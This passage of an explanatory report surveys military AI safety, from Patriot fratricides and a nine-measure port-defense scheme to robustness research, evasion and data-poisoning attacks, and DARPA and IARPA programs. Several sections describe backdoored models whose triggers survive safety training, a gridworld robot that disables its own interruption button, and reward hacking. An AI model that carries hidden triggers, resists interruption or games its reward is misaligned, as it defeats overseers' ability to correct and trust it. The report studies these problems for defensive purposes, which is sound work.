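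The two accounts imply different remedies. If an operator approved a bad recommendation, the Army needed more sceptical operators. If an officer did not realise that his order would launch a missile, the Army needed clearer controls, or at least training in what each mode did. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reported US Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, but this does not establish which account is right.

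The Defense Science Board (2005) thought there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents. It identified three broader shortfalls: the electronic system for telling friend from foe worked very poorly, air defense units did not share a common picture of the sky, and Patriot's crews "were trained to trust the system's software". Lewis had briefed the Board's task force on Patriot, so the short account in his Navy plan is probably a deliberate simplification.

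His naval cases involve people who failed to use good information. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew misread the aircraft's altitude and identification signal. In 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a commercial ship, although available digital tracking data could have helped its crew avoid the collision.

Lewis also cited an experiment on trust in robots. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how researchers asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For others, it stopped and an experimenter told them it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm.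 The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had entered by, and all of them followed its directions, however poorly it had performed earlier. Volunteers questioned the robot only if it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

Students in an unfamiliar building are a weak substitute for trained crews, and in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had instead distrusted a robot that had made mistakes. Still, the experiment suggests that time pressure can override what people have just learned about a machine, which is a serious problem in air defense.

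None of these cases involved machine learning. Patriot's automatic mode used engagement logic adapted from Safeguard, an early-1970s anti-missile system, and a hidden researcher controlled the robot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* still lists the F/A-18 case as a failure of an AI system. The accidents are good evidence of how people work with automated machines of any kind, but they don't support Lewis's separate claims about AI's unpredictability.

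### "Goldilocks" trust

Lewis wanted operators to have "Goldilocks" trust in AI, neither too much nor too little. In 2018 he had called this "appropriate trust" and defined it as trust that matches a system's capabilities and limitations in a particular setting. Some units in Iraq and Afghanistan had too little trust in new systems. They kept using familiar weapons and surveillance equipment when better systems were available, because they did not fully understand what the new ones would do.

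Whether a machine deserves trust can depend on the conditions it is used in. Patriot dealt with nine enemy missiles in Iraq while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If it had misclassified one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so roughly three alarms in ten would have been false. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same error rate would have made fewer than one alarm in 200 false. The Defense Science Board similarly said that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, 18 percent of Patriot's engagements in the war were fratricides.

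Lewis's remedy was to give crews and commanders experience with a system before they depended on it. In exercises, they would learn both how to operate it and how well it performed. He thought systems that adapt would require more of this training, over a wider range of situations.

Hawley was less optimistic. He had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 working paper, 11 years before the fratricides. By 2017 he was no longer sure what adequate training would mean for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for long periods, and they cannot judge when to intervene if they have lost track of the situation. He called reliable supervision of such a system "an unreasonable performance expectation". If he is right, a crew that knows exactly how far to trust its machine might still fail to stop it in time.

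### Nine ways to reduce risk at a port

Lewis divided the safety of autonomous weapons into a technical part, which covers bias, predictability and cybersecurity, and an operational part, for which he listed nine measures. He used the defense of a naval port to illustrate two of them, the concept of operations and the system's characteristics. The table extends his example to all nine, using a hypothetical case in which armed, uncrewed boats guard a harbor against small craft carrying explosives.

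| Measure | At the port | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shape the environment | Buoys keep fishing boats farther out, leaving more time to react | The harbor |
| Shape the concept of operations | Sensors and weapons are far enough forward to allow a warning before any shot | The defense plan |
| Adjust the system's characteristics | The boats carry loudspeakers and a means of disabling a ship | Equipment |
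| Maintain situational awareness | Staff keep track of every vessel from the moment it enters the bay | Procedures |
| Choose the mode of autonomy | The boats normally need approval to fire, and act alone only under mass attack | Orders and settings |
| Supervise | An operator watches where ferries and friendly ships are, and can intervene | Staffing |
| Limit military effects | The boats have small weapons and may not fire on their own in the ferry lane | Weapons and orders |
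| Accept risk to uncrewed craft | A boat moves in for a closer look, since nobody is aboard | Tactics |
| Prepare contingency routines | A boat that loses its link to jamming returns to dock | Programmed rules |

Suppose a fishing boat's engine fails at night, the boat drifts toward a warship, and the recognition software wrongly labels it an attacker. A guard boat might then open fire. With the nine measures in place, the staff may already know whose boat it is, the guard boat can approach and hail it, and an operator has time to refuse permission to shoot. In this case, the measures prevent deaths without correcting the software's error. Most of them change how the Navy arranges and runs the defense. A few involve equipment or programmed rules, and none requires a better recognition algorithm.

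The main strength of the operational approach is that the Navy could apply it without waiting for researchers to solve the problems of machine learning. But a warning gives a real attacker more time, and a guard boat that moves in close could alarm a foreign patrol vessel and cause the escalation that Lewis wanted to avoid. He did not estimate how much any measure would reduce the risk. He accepted that international law permits more risk when the military need is greater, so a commander expecting an attack could reasonably use fewer restrictions than one guarding a quiet port.

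Lewis disputed the belief that safety makes a force less effective. When special operations forces in Afghanistan re-examined their targeting to protect civilians, they caused fewer civilian casualties and succeeded in more of their missions. Leveson, by contrast, treats safety as a constraint that usually competes with the mission. Both can be right, because better target identification improves both safety and effectiveness, while holding fire until a boat has answered a warning may improve only safety.

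In the monitoring step, the Navy would run repeated experiments in port defense, trying different combinations of the nine measures, assessing the results in detail, and revising its tactics and equipment. It could start before it had the technology, as the Marine Corps did when it set up a squadron to develop helicopter tactics before it had any helicopters. Lewis wanted the assessments to show why a tactic worked or failed, not just whether it passed, but he let the Navy decide what to measure.

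### "The forgotten stepchild of ethics"

Lewis complained that in the Department and in public debate, safety could "appear to be the forgotten stepchild of ethics". The word "ethics" had come to cover almost every worry about military AI. The Defense Innovation Board was drafting ethical principles and the JAIC wanted to hire ethicists, but he saw no comparable steps for safety. He argued that the two subjects need different experts. An ethicist can help decide whether a use of AI fits American values, but preventing a drone from firing on a friendly convoy requires technical and operational knowledge.

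In September 2019 he wrote that a focus on ethics "will not address these issues in a satisfactory manner". In the revised edition that CNA released a month later, this became "will not necessarily address these issues".

The softer wording proved more accurate. Technology experts wrote the Board's ethical principles, which covered testing, shutdown and escalation, so an "ethics" process could include the people Lewis wanted. His concern still had some basis, because the version the Department adopted omitted escalation, one of his three kinds of safety failure.

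CNA later put safety under ethics. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) extracted 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents, some of them by groups that wanted to ban autonomous weapons. They removed duplicates and concerns that were not legal or ethical, which left 565 questions in 13 categories. Many of these are about safety, such as whether a system can tell when an object is unlike anything in its training data, whether it can recognise and stop emergent behavior, and whether it can return to base after losing contact with its operators.

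Engineers were to turn the questions into contract requirements, and commanders were to use them as a checklist before a mission. If an answer reveals a greater risk, *Checklist Advances the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*, CNA's January 2022 announcement, advises finding an alternative, reducing the risk, or deciding whether to take responsibility for it. At the port, a commander might learn that the guard boats cannot report their own malfunctions. She could use crewed boats instead, add an observer on the pier, or accept the risk for one night.

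Stumborg and colleagues wanted every question to be "measurable and testable", but most call for a yes-or-no answer. A guard boat that returns to dock nine times out of ten after losing its link might earn a "yes", even though the one failure could be dangerous. Some questions are also hard to test, such as whether a system can tell whether a target is valuable enough to risk collateral damage. The study does not rank the questions, because their importance depends on the mission, so a commander with little time has to choose among them.

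The Navy also sponsored research that treated safety as an engineering subject. In *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (2021), Johnson, Miller and colleagues studied how AI decision aids for air and missile defense could fail. They traced the dangers to AI's adaptiveness, its data and the way people and machines work together. The remedies they proposed were inherently safe designs, safety reserves, ways to fail safely and procedural safeguards, which are much closer to traditional system safety than to ethics.

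Lewis was therefore right that "ethics" had become the official heading, but wrong to expect that safety would not be examined under it. Placing safety under ethics did, however, leave it vulnerable to changes in ethics policy, such as those Hegseth made in January 2026.

### General AI, set aside in a footnote

Lewis opened the Navy plan with Skynet, the military computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, and assured readers that the Department could not build one even if it wanted to. He distinguished narrow AI, which solves one problem and cannot adapt to even slight changes in it, from general AI, which could handle undefined and changing situations. He wrote that general AI was "not present today or likely to be in the near future, if ever", and later added that experts agreed it was decades away, if it was possible at all. In 2018 he had cited one researcher's estimate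 that it was 50 to 250 years away.

Lewis qualified this in a footnote. After quoting Elon Musk's warning that a superintelligent AI could become "an immortal dictator", he wrote, "This is not to say that such risks should be downplayed." He said they belonged in "a separate discussion on future threats", apart from immediate and near-term uses. He was limiting the scope of his plan, and did not argue that general AI would be safe. But he did not say who should hold the separate discussion, and in the main text he referred to "the non-existent threat of Terminators". He had been more constructive in 2018, when he wrote that it was worth anticipating the legal implications of general AI early.

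Critics of autonomous weapons feared that nobody would be held accountable for a crime committed by a machine. Lewis replied in 2018 that a narrow AI system is a tool with no will or intent of its own, so the chain of command remains responsible for it, as for any other weapon. He acknowledged that this argument would not apply to a general AI making its own decisions on the battlefield.

The forecast that general AI was decades away reflected what people believed in 2018 and 2019. By late 2026 the leading AI models could write software, prove new theorems and answer questions on most subjects, often working for long periods without supervision. Whether they count as general AI depends on the definition, since Lewis also required a machine to understand and learn as people do. They clearly do not fit his description of AI that fails as soon as its problem changes slightly. The Department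 now wants to deploy such models soon after their release, so the "future threats" he set aside are much harder to separate from near-term uses. Most of his nine measures would still help if one of these models steered the guard boats, though a routine that sends a boat back to dock would protect people only if the model followed it.

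## Robustness: performance under unfamiliar conditions and attack

Most of Lewis's nine measures limit the harm after recognition software has made a mistake. Research on robustness aimed to make such mistakes rarer. Defense writing used "robust" to describe performance under both unfamiliar conditions and attack, although these are different problems. Mud on a camera or an enemy's misleading road sign could make a driverless truck crash, but the enemy will keep trying other methods if the sign fails.

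Defense writers had practical reasons for using "robustness" to cover both unfamiliar conditions and attack. Forces fight in places they did not train for, against people who want their equipment to fail, and a crew whose drone misbehaves may not know whether the weather or the enemy caused it. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017) gave a new DARPA program the goal of guaranteeing "safety properties in adversarial environments". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, the Air Force's cyber policy chief, said that troops had to be able to trust AI, and that if an adversary could inject uncertainty into any part of a decision, "we're kind of dead in the water".

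A model learns from a limited range of examples and tends to make more errors outside that range. This is why distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use, is a problem. Adversarial examples, which someone has altered to cause an error, typically lie outside the range too, so the CSET analyst Lohn (2020) treated them as a subset of the wider problem in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*.

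### Average-case and worst-case error

Let f be a classifier, x an input such as a photograph, y the correct label for it, and D the mix of inputs and labels that the classifier will meet. Then

average-case error = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn at random from D.

A classifier's error rate is the probability that it gets a randomly drawn input wrong. Engineers estimate it by counting errors on a test set. They usually make the test set by holding back part of the data they collected for training, so the estimate applies only to conditions like those in training.

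Suppose a drone's classifier identifies vehicles with 95 percent accuracy on its test data, which come from a desert, but with only 60 percent accuracy in unfamiliar scenes such as snow. If a fifth of the images in use are unfamiliar, its accuracy will be

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.76 + 0.12 = 0.88.

The error rate has risen from 5 to 12 percent. For a planner who expects snow in half the images, the same calculation gives an error rate of 22.5 percent.

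The 88 percent figure is an average over images that no enemy selected. An enemy who knows the classifier does badly in snow can move his trucks only when it snows, reducing its accuracy to 60 percent. If he also has a copy of the model, he can try different ways of parking or covering a truck until he finds one that the model gets wrong. If each attempt had an independent 40 percent chance of success, ten attempts would give him a 99.4 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.6¹⁰). He could then reuse that method every time, bringing the classifier's accuracy against him close to zero while its average accuracy remained 88 percent.

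Researchers therefore use a second measure for attacks. Let δ be a change to the input, ‖δ‖ the size of that change, and ε the largest size allowed. Then

worst-case error = Pr[f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε], with (x, y) drawn at random from D.

The worst-case error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong when an attacker can change each one by up to ε. It is never lower than the average-case error, because the attacker can leave an input unchanged (δ = 0), but it can be much higher. A classifier with an average-case error of 5 percent has a worst-case error of 100 percent if every image it gets right has a version within ε that it gets wrong.

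The result also depends on how engineers measure the size of a change to an image. They might limit the largest change to any one pixel, or the average change across all pixels. A guarantee against faint changes throughout the image does not cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal.

### Evasion, poisoning and hidden triggers

In an evasion attack, someone alters the input to a finished model. *Hacking AI* (Lohn 2020), a CSET primer for policymakers, demonstrated this with a photograph of Healy Hall, a towered building at Georgetown University. A common image classifier labelled it a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After many small changes that people would find hard to notice, the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. Image classifiers are especially vulnerable because an attacker can adjust every pixel, while models with few inputs offer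 fewer opportunities.

Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier, an advantage he compared to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against others of its type. The same altered picture would still have a good chance of fooling classifiers he had no copy of, but it would be harder to make them all answer "triceratops".

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. Lohn imagined a manufacturing company whose software uses past demand to decide how many parts to send to each factory. An enemy alters the records so that a large shipment of screws to Kazakhstan appears to predict that Syria will need half as much tank oil. The enemy can then cause an oil shortage in Syria by having extra screws sent to Kazakhstan. This may not require breaking into the system, since developers often start from public data that outsiders can alter.

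The Syrian example also involves a hidden trigger, which Lohn likened to a "Pavlovian bell". The model behaves normally until a particular input sets off the behavior the attacker wants. Researchers call such a model "trojaned" or say that it has a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an early demonstration in which a traffic-sign classifier did well on its test data but misread stop signs that carried a simple visual mark. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose such a flaw because the test data seldom contain the trigger.

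Lohn thought defenders were losing because their techniques worked only against narrow kinds of attack, and because retraining a model took more resources than finding a new way to fool it. He expected robustness to come mainly from the design of the whole system. For example, a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign may still stop if its laser detects crossing traffic, or if its software assumes that a junction probably has a stop sign.

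### Error rates and safety integrity levels

In his paper on brittleness, Lohn considered how accurate AI would have to be for engineers to certify it. Many industries assign each safety function a safety integrity level, which indicates roughly how rarely it may fail. The table gives his approximate figures for IEC 61508, a cross-industry standard for electronic safety systems.

| Safety integrity level | Tolerable failure rate in continuous use | Tolerable failure rate in occasional use |
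|---|---|---|
| 4 (strictest) | 1 in 100 million hours | 1 in 10,000 uses |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 1,000 uses |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 1 in 100 uses |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 10 uses |

The strictest aviation level allows one failure in a billion hours. Lohn used these numbers to give AI designers a sense of scale, but acknowledged that they simplify the standards. Some of the standards, including the Defense Department's 2012 safety standard, avoid putting a probability on software failure.

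The best classifiers of 2020 had accuracies in the high 90s, in percent, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, when allowed five guesses per picture. That is good enough for level 1 in occasional use. With a single guess, their accuracies were in the high 80s, so they were wrong more than one time in ten and fell short of level 1.

Continuous use requires far higher accuracy. A vehicle that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. Aviation's lowest level with a numerical limit allows one failure in 1,000 hours. Under that limit, the vehicle could misread only one image in 36 million, an accuracy of about 99.999997 percent. The comparison is harsh, since a single misread image will seldom cause an accident. Lohn's image results describe models that are now out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any classifier that processes ten images a second.

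Engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts. If two independent sensors each fail in one use in 100, both will fail in only one use in 10,000. An attack can remove that independence, because one altered picture can fool several classifiers. A second camera with similar software may therefore add much less protection against an enemy than against dirt on the lens.

Lohn disputed the common criticism that AI was "brittle", meaning that it worked well within certain limits and broke down outside them. He argued that AI was too unreliable for critical systems even in familiar conditions, and that its performance usually declined gradually in unfamiliar ones. He altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening or covering part of the image, at ten levels of severity. He then tested five neural networks that had not been trained for these alterations.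 Accuracy often fell slowly, though the pattern varied with the network and the alteration. Many small spots, similar to falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area.

He found a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system. On clear recordings of people reading aloud, it got 5.15 percent of words wrong, compared with 5.83 percent for human transcribers. With real background noise, its error rate rose to 21.59 percent and theirs to 11.84 percent, so it lost more accuracy than they did but still got most words right.

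These are average-case results, so they show little about how the systems would perform under attack. Lohn recognised the difference, writing that "snow will not change the way it falls" to interfere with an algorithm. He also suggested that the networks' decline was not starkly different from a human's, but this is tentative because he did not test people on his altered pictures.

A common remedy for distribution shift is a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs and hands control to a person or a back-up system. Lohn thought this had limited value. A car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger, and a military machine may be out of contact with its operators. He proposed a further set of integrity levels based on how far conditions depart from the training data, from "near" to "very far". Certifiers would estimate how often a system would meet each kind of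 condition and set an acceptable error rate for it. They could use weather records to estimate how often it would meet snow, but they have no such records for estimating what an enemy will do.

### Assured Autonomy

DARPA's Assured Autonomy program dealt mainly with unfamiliar conditions. Presenting it in August 2017, Neema cited a RAND estimate that proving a driverless car safe by ordinary road testing could take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. He wanted mathematical proofs and simulations to replace most of those trials, together with monitors that would detect distribution shift and enforce safety limits while the system was running. The evidence for the system's safety would also be updated as conditions changed.

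His example was a robotic ship that had to follow another vessel without breaking the international rules for avoiding collisions. The ship's classifier might work less well outside the waters where engineers had trained it. A proof of safety that assumed the classifier worked would then no longer hold, so a monitor had to check that assumption at sea.

Neema offered illustrative targets for the program's three phases. The monitors' share of a system's computing resources was to fall from 50 to 10 percent. The number of physical trials needed for assurance was to fall by a factor of 1,000, from between 10,000 and 100,000 to between 10 and 100. These targets concerned the resources needed to show that a system was safe, and none set an acceptable accident rate.

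DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the results of the first phase. A small test aircraft steered around an obstacle while taxiing and stopped when its camera image was obscured or noisy. An Army vehicle used a mathematically verified method to distinguish open ground from obstacles. An undersea vehicle inspected seafloor equipment without a map, using less time and energy than before. The taxiing test came closest to addressing both unfamiliar conditions and attack, since a monitor that detects a bad image can trigger the same response whether fog or an enemy caused it. But an attacker may design an input that also passes the monitor's checks.

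Neema said at the time that the technology needed more work before real-world use, including better coverage of hazards and more robustness to changes in the environment. The program was due to end in 2022. The abstract of DARPA's *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a toolbox, a competition for verifying neural networks, and a community of researchers "in AI safety". These are useful products, but readers cannot tell from them whether the number of trials fell a thousandfold.

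### Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception

DARPA invited proposals for its program on attacks against AI on 12 February 2019, the day the Defense Department released the summary of its AI strategy. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) called for a theory of why models are vulnerable, defenses that would work against broad classes of attack, and a testbed for comparing those defenses. Researchers had to protect models that handled still images and either sound or video. The attacker might know everything about the model, only be able to query it, or know almost nothing about it.

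The leading defense in 2019 was adversarial training, in which engineers repeatedly search for small changes to an input that fool a model and train it to answer correctly despite them. DARPA considered this promising because it worked against any attack that kept its changes within a chosen size limit. But it was slow, and attackers could get past it with changes that were small by some other measure.

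DARPA excluded "general noise robustness" from the program, separating attacks from unfamiliar conditions, which defense writers had treated together. It explained that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would occur so rarely by chance that a designer concerned only with random noise could ignore them.

To measure success, DARPA compared a model's accuracy in four situations:

- N: no attack and no defense;
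- P: under attack with no defense;
- B: under attack with an existing defense;
- M: under attack with the new defense.

Its main score was (M − P) / (N − P), the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovered. A second score, (M − P) / (B − P), divided this recovery by that of the existing defense. Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 95 percent (N) to 5 percent (P), an existing defense restores it to 35 percent (B), and a new one restores it to 70 percent (M). The new defense has recovered 65 of the 90 lost points, a main score of 0.72. The existing defense recovered 30 points, so the second score is 65/30, or about 2.2. Both scores would have met the second-phase targets for images, which were above 0.7 and above 2.

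By the third phase, DARPA wanted image defenses to score above 0.95 on the first measure and above 3 on the second. In this example, even a defense that restored all the lost accuracy would score exactly 3 on the second measure and miss the target. For sound and video, the final target on that measure was 100. Unless a defense made the model more accurate than it was before the attack, it could reach 100 only if the existing defense had recovered less than 1 percent of the loss. The first score was therefore more meaningful.

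Both scores also depended on the attack. DARPA told researchers to use published attacks rather than invent new ones, so a high score would mean that a defense had stopped the attacks then known. DARPA (2021) described Armory, the program's testbed, as a way to test defenses against "known attacks". An enemy has no reason to publish its methods, and Lohn had found that even a slight change to an attack could defeat a defense.

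GARD was winding down in fiscal 2024. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the CDAO. Military testers could adapt the tools for their own systems. DARPA's program web page, *GARD*, lists a software toolbox called Armory for attacking and defending models, a dataset of physical patches that can deceive object detectors, and training materials. Neither Turek's account nor the page includes scores against the 2019 targets. Researchers outside the program can now compare defenses more easily, but this falls short of the guarantee in the program's name.

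### TrojAI

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, announced TrojAI in February 2019 and began the work in 2020. IARPA wanted software that could examine a finished model and determine whether someone had planted a hidden trigger in it, because an agency that obtains a model from a company or the internet often cannot inspect the training data.

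The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the tests with other partners. In each round the evaluators prepared a mixture of clean and trojaned models, withheld some from the competing teams, and scored the teams' software on how well it distinguished clean models from trojaned ones. The rounds began with image classifiers in 2020 and later covered language tasks, object detection, malware detection and, in 2024, large language models. From 2022 IARPA also wanted ways to remove a trigger without making the model much less accurate.

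By January 2026, Reese and colleagues had identified two main detection methods. One looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast, but much less effective on large models than on small ones. The other, trigger inversion, works backward to find an input pattern that would activate the hidden behavior. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition. Detectors developed for images often failed on language, and no team could remove a trigger and be certain that the model was clean.

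The program also found "natural trojans", which are weaknesses that nobody planted but that can arise from accidental flaws in the training data. For example, a model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate cows with grass, and an enemy could exploit that shortcut much as he would a deliberate trigger. In one analysis, a model with no planted trojan performed markedly differently at recognising military facilities in images taken between eight and nine in the morning. Reese and colleagues called the analysis exploratory, and this window gave the most extreme result of the many they tried, so the exact hour may mean little.

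### The boundary between safety and security

Computer security specialists classify attacks by whether they damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and Lohn applied the same categories to machine learning. An enemy who queries a medical model to learn whose records its developers used breaches confidentiality but causes no accident. Safety and security overlap when an enemy attacks a system's integrity, for example by making a drone misidentify its target, because the result may be the same as that of an ordinary malfunction.

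When DARPA (2019) launched GARD, it called deception an "acute safety challenge". Its example was an altered stop sign that a driverless car read as a 45 mph speed limit. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would not count a resulting crash as an accident, because its definition excludes attacks. The 2012 safety standard counts only unintended harm as a mishap, so the crash would qualify if judged by the intentions of the car's owner, but not if judged by those of the person who altered the sign.

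This distinction affects how engineers can use the risk grid. They can estimate how often mud will hide a sign, but an enemy can alter every sign on a supply route. Berzins had objected that the formula for risk assumes a constant probability, and that assumption fails most clearly when an attack is deliberate. Engineers then have to consider what an enemy could do, what resources he would need and how much he would gain.

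Lohn gave a reason to treat unfamiliar conditions and attack as partly separate subjects. Anyone who knows cars can drain a vehicle's brake fluid, but nobody calls cars brittle for that reason, and society relies partly on the law to prevent it. This argument is good for civilian cars but much weaker for weapons, since the law will not deter an enemy who is already trying to destroy them.

Security, unlike system safety, also includes attacking other people's systems. Lohn considered whether the United States should exploit these weaknesses in its adversaries' AI. He concluded that the benefits often would not outweigh the drawbacks, partly because the United States had the most to lose if AI proved vulnerable. CSET's *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* later urged researchers to work with cybersecurity specialists on realistic threats, and asked federal agencies to clarify how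 AI security fit within their jurisdictions.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 DARPA was still trying to find out how much these attacks mattered in combat. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, told prospective contractors that nobody had demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield were unknown. ZDNet's *These experts are racing to protect AI from hackers* had quoted Draper, who managed GARD, as saying that the amount of adversarial AI in practice was "very small", though he expected it to grow.

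Bastian added that the Department had no teams testing AI by attacking it under operational conditions, so the lack of demonstrated attacks is weak evidence of safety. Most academic work had attacked a model in isolation. SABER was to test complete machines, measuring how much an attack reduced a driverless vehicle's average speed or a drone's rate of successful missions, and how much time and money the attack required. Unlike GARD's accuracy scores, these measures would show whether a misclassified image affected a mission.

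The evidence on hidden triggers is more recent and more discouraging. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that large language models "represent a security crisis". A trigger in such a model can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, as well as a visible mark or a particular word, so older detectors have far too many possibilities to search. They also cited research in which models trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger continued to do so after standard safety training. In some cases, training the models against adversarial inputs taught them to recognize their triggers better, which hid the behavior without removing it.

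In 2022, DARPA sought systems that would be "robust, assured, and, therefore, trustworthy" because they combined machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which follows explicit logical rules. Its later CLARA program has a similar aim. Machine learning alone remains hard to explain and verify, which has slowed its adoption in critical military uses, according to *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

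## CSET's three kinds of AI failure

In 2021, CSET explained AI safety to policymakers under the headings of robustness, specification and assurance. Specification means telling a system what it should do. Assurance, in CSET's usage, means that people can monitor, understand and control a system while it runs. CSET credited these categories to DeepMind, where researchers had been studying the same problems with far more powerful systems in mind.

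### DeepMind's categories

Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team published the scheme in a blog post on 27 September 2018. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, summarise it with the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner:

- A specification problem is a gap between the goal people intended and the goal that a system's behavior reveals. A vacuum that earns a reward for collecting dirt might puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever.
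- A robustness problem occurs when something disturbs a system and it then behaves unsafely. The vacuum might break a vase because it saw none in training and has no idea that vases are fragile.
- An assurance problem concerns understanding a system and keeping control of it. People may be unable to interpret the vacuum's decisions, or to switch it off easily and safely.

A year earlier, DeepMind researchers had drawn the line between specification and robustness more formally. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of small test worlds, each a grid of at most ten cells by ten, for programs that learn from rewards. Every world has two ways of keeping score. The reward function, R, is what the program learns from. The performance function, R*, measures what the designers really want, including safety, and the program never sees it. Then

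R = R*: a robustness problem;

R ≠ R*: a specification problem.

If the two functions match, the program has the right objective but may still fail to achieve it, for example because the layout has changed since training. If they differ, the program can score very well on its own function but badly on its designers' function.

One of the worlds is a warehouse in which a robot gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point for every step. The short route crosses a cell where the robot has a 50 percent chance of being stopped and held until step 100. A longer route passes a button that disables the stopping mechanism. Suppose the short route takes 7 steps and the long one 13. The average scores are then

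short route: 0.5 × (50 − 7) + 0.5 × (−100) = −28.5;

long route: 50 − 13 = 37.

A robot that maximises its reward will press the button, although nobody taught it to resist interruption. The designers' performance function counts only uninterrupted runs. On those runs, the short route scores 43 and the long route scores 37, so the designers prefer the short route.

Leike and colleagues classified this as a specification problem because its cause is an incomplete reward. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the 2018 scheme as putting switching a system off under assurance, because a failure there results in a loss of control. The same failure can therefore count as either, depending on whether one looks at its cause or its effect.

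Leike and colleagues chose their problems with "very powerful artificial agents" in mind, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). They called these long-term challenges, complementary to the short-term safety of existing systems. Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's work on making current systems safe and robust, thought the two shared most of their problems. In an interview published as *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris 2019), he named one problem specific to AGI. Engineers can specify a machine's behavior in one narrow domain with a limited language, but he did not know what language would suffice for a machine that could solve any problem. If Kohli was right, DeepMind's idea of robustness could be applied to ordinary systems with little loss, but applying its idea of specification to them would leave out the hardest problem.

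### The *Key Concepts* briefs

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a series of short briefs for policymakers, defined AI safety as machine learning research to find the causes of "unintended behavior" and develop tools that make systems safe and reliable. Tim Rudner was a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford, and Helen Toner was CSET's director of strategy. They saw a need for this research because engineers can show that an aircraft's control system is extremely unlikely to fail, but have no comparable method for machine learning.

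This definition is narrower than CNA's idea of safety because it covers only technical research on machine learning. The limit to machine learning excludes the automatic mode of the Patriot missile system. In the series' opening overview, CSET also set aside how to integrate AI into existing networks and how to train its operators, though it called both worthy of substantial attention. Most of the nine measures that Lewis proposed for defending a port would fall outside the definition. The definition is also broader than the Department's 2012 safety standard in one respect, because it includes unintended behavior that hurts no one.

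**Specification.** A machine learning system improves by adjusting itself to score better on an objective function, a formula that measures how well it is doing. But designers can usually write down only a simplified stand-in for what they want, as Rudner and Toner (2021) explained in the December brief on specification. The brief separates three levels of specification. The table applies them to two of the brief's examples, a tool Amazon developed to rate job applicants and a training course that managers make compulsory.

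| Level | Amazon's rating tool | Compulsory training |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal: what the designer wants | High ratings for strong candidates | Employees who understand the subject |
| Design: what the designer actually asks for | High ratings for résumés like those of people Amazon had hired | Attendance once a year |
| Revealed: what happens | Lower ratings for résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain" | Employees sit through a session and mostly ignore it |

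Rudner and Toner use the term "specification gaming" for reward hacking, in which a system scores well by a trick. In a racing video game, an AI system steering a boat learned to earn points by circling in a harbor and repeatedly setting the boat on fire, without finishing the race. Animals do this too. A captive dolphin in Mississippi got fish for bringing trash to its handler, so it hid trash in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces to trade one at a time.

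CSET's researchers thought engineers would catch the crudest cases before a system left the laboratory, and that policymakers should worry more about errors that appear slowly or only at large scale. For example, a social media company might tell its software to maximise the time people spend on a site, and find much later that extremist material is an effective way to keep some users there.

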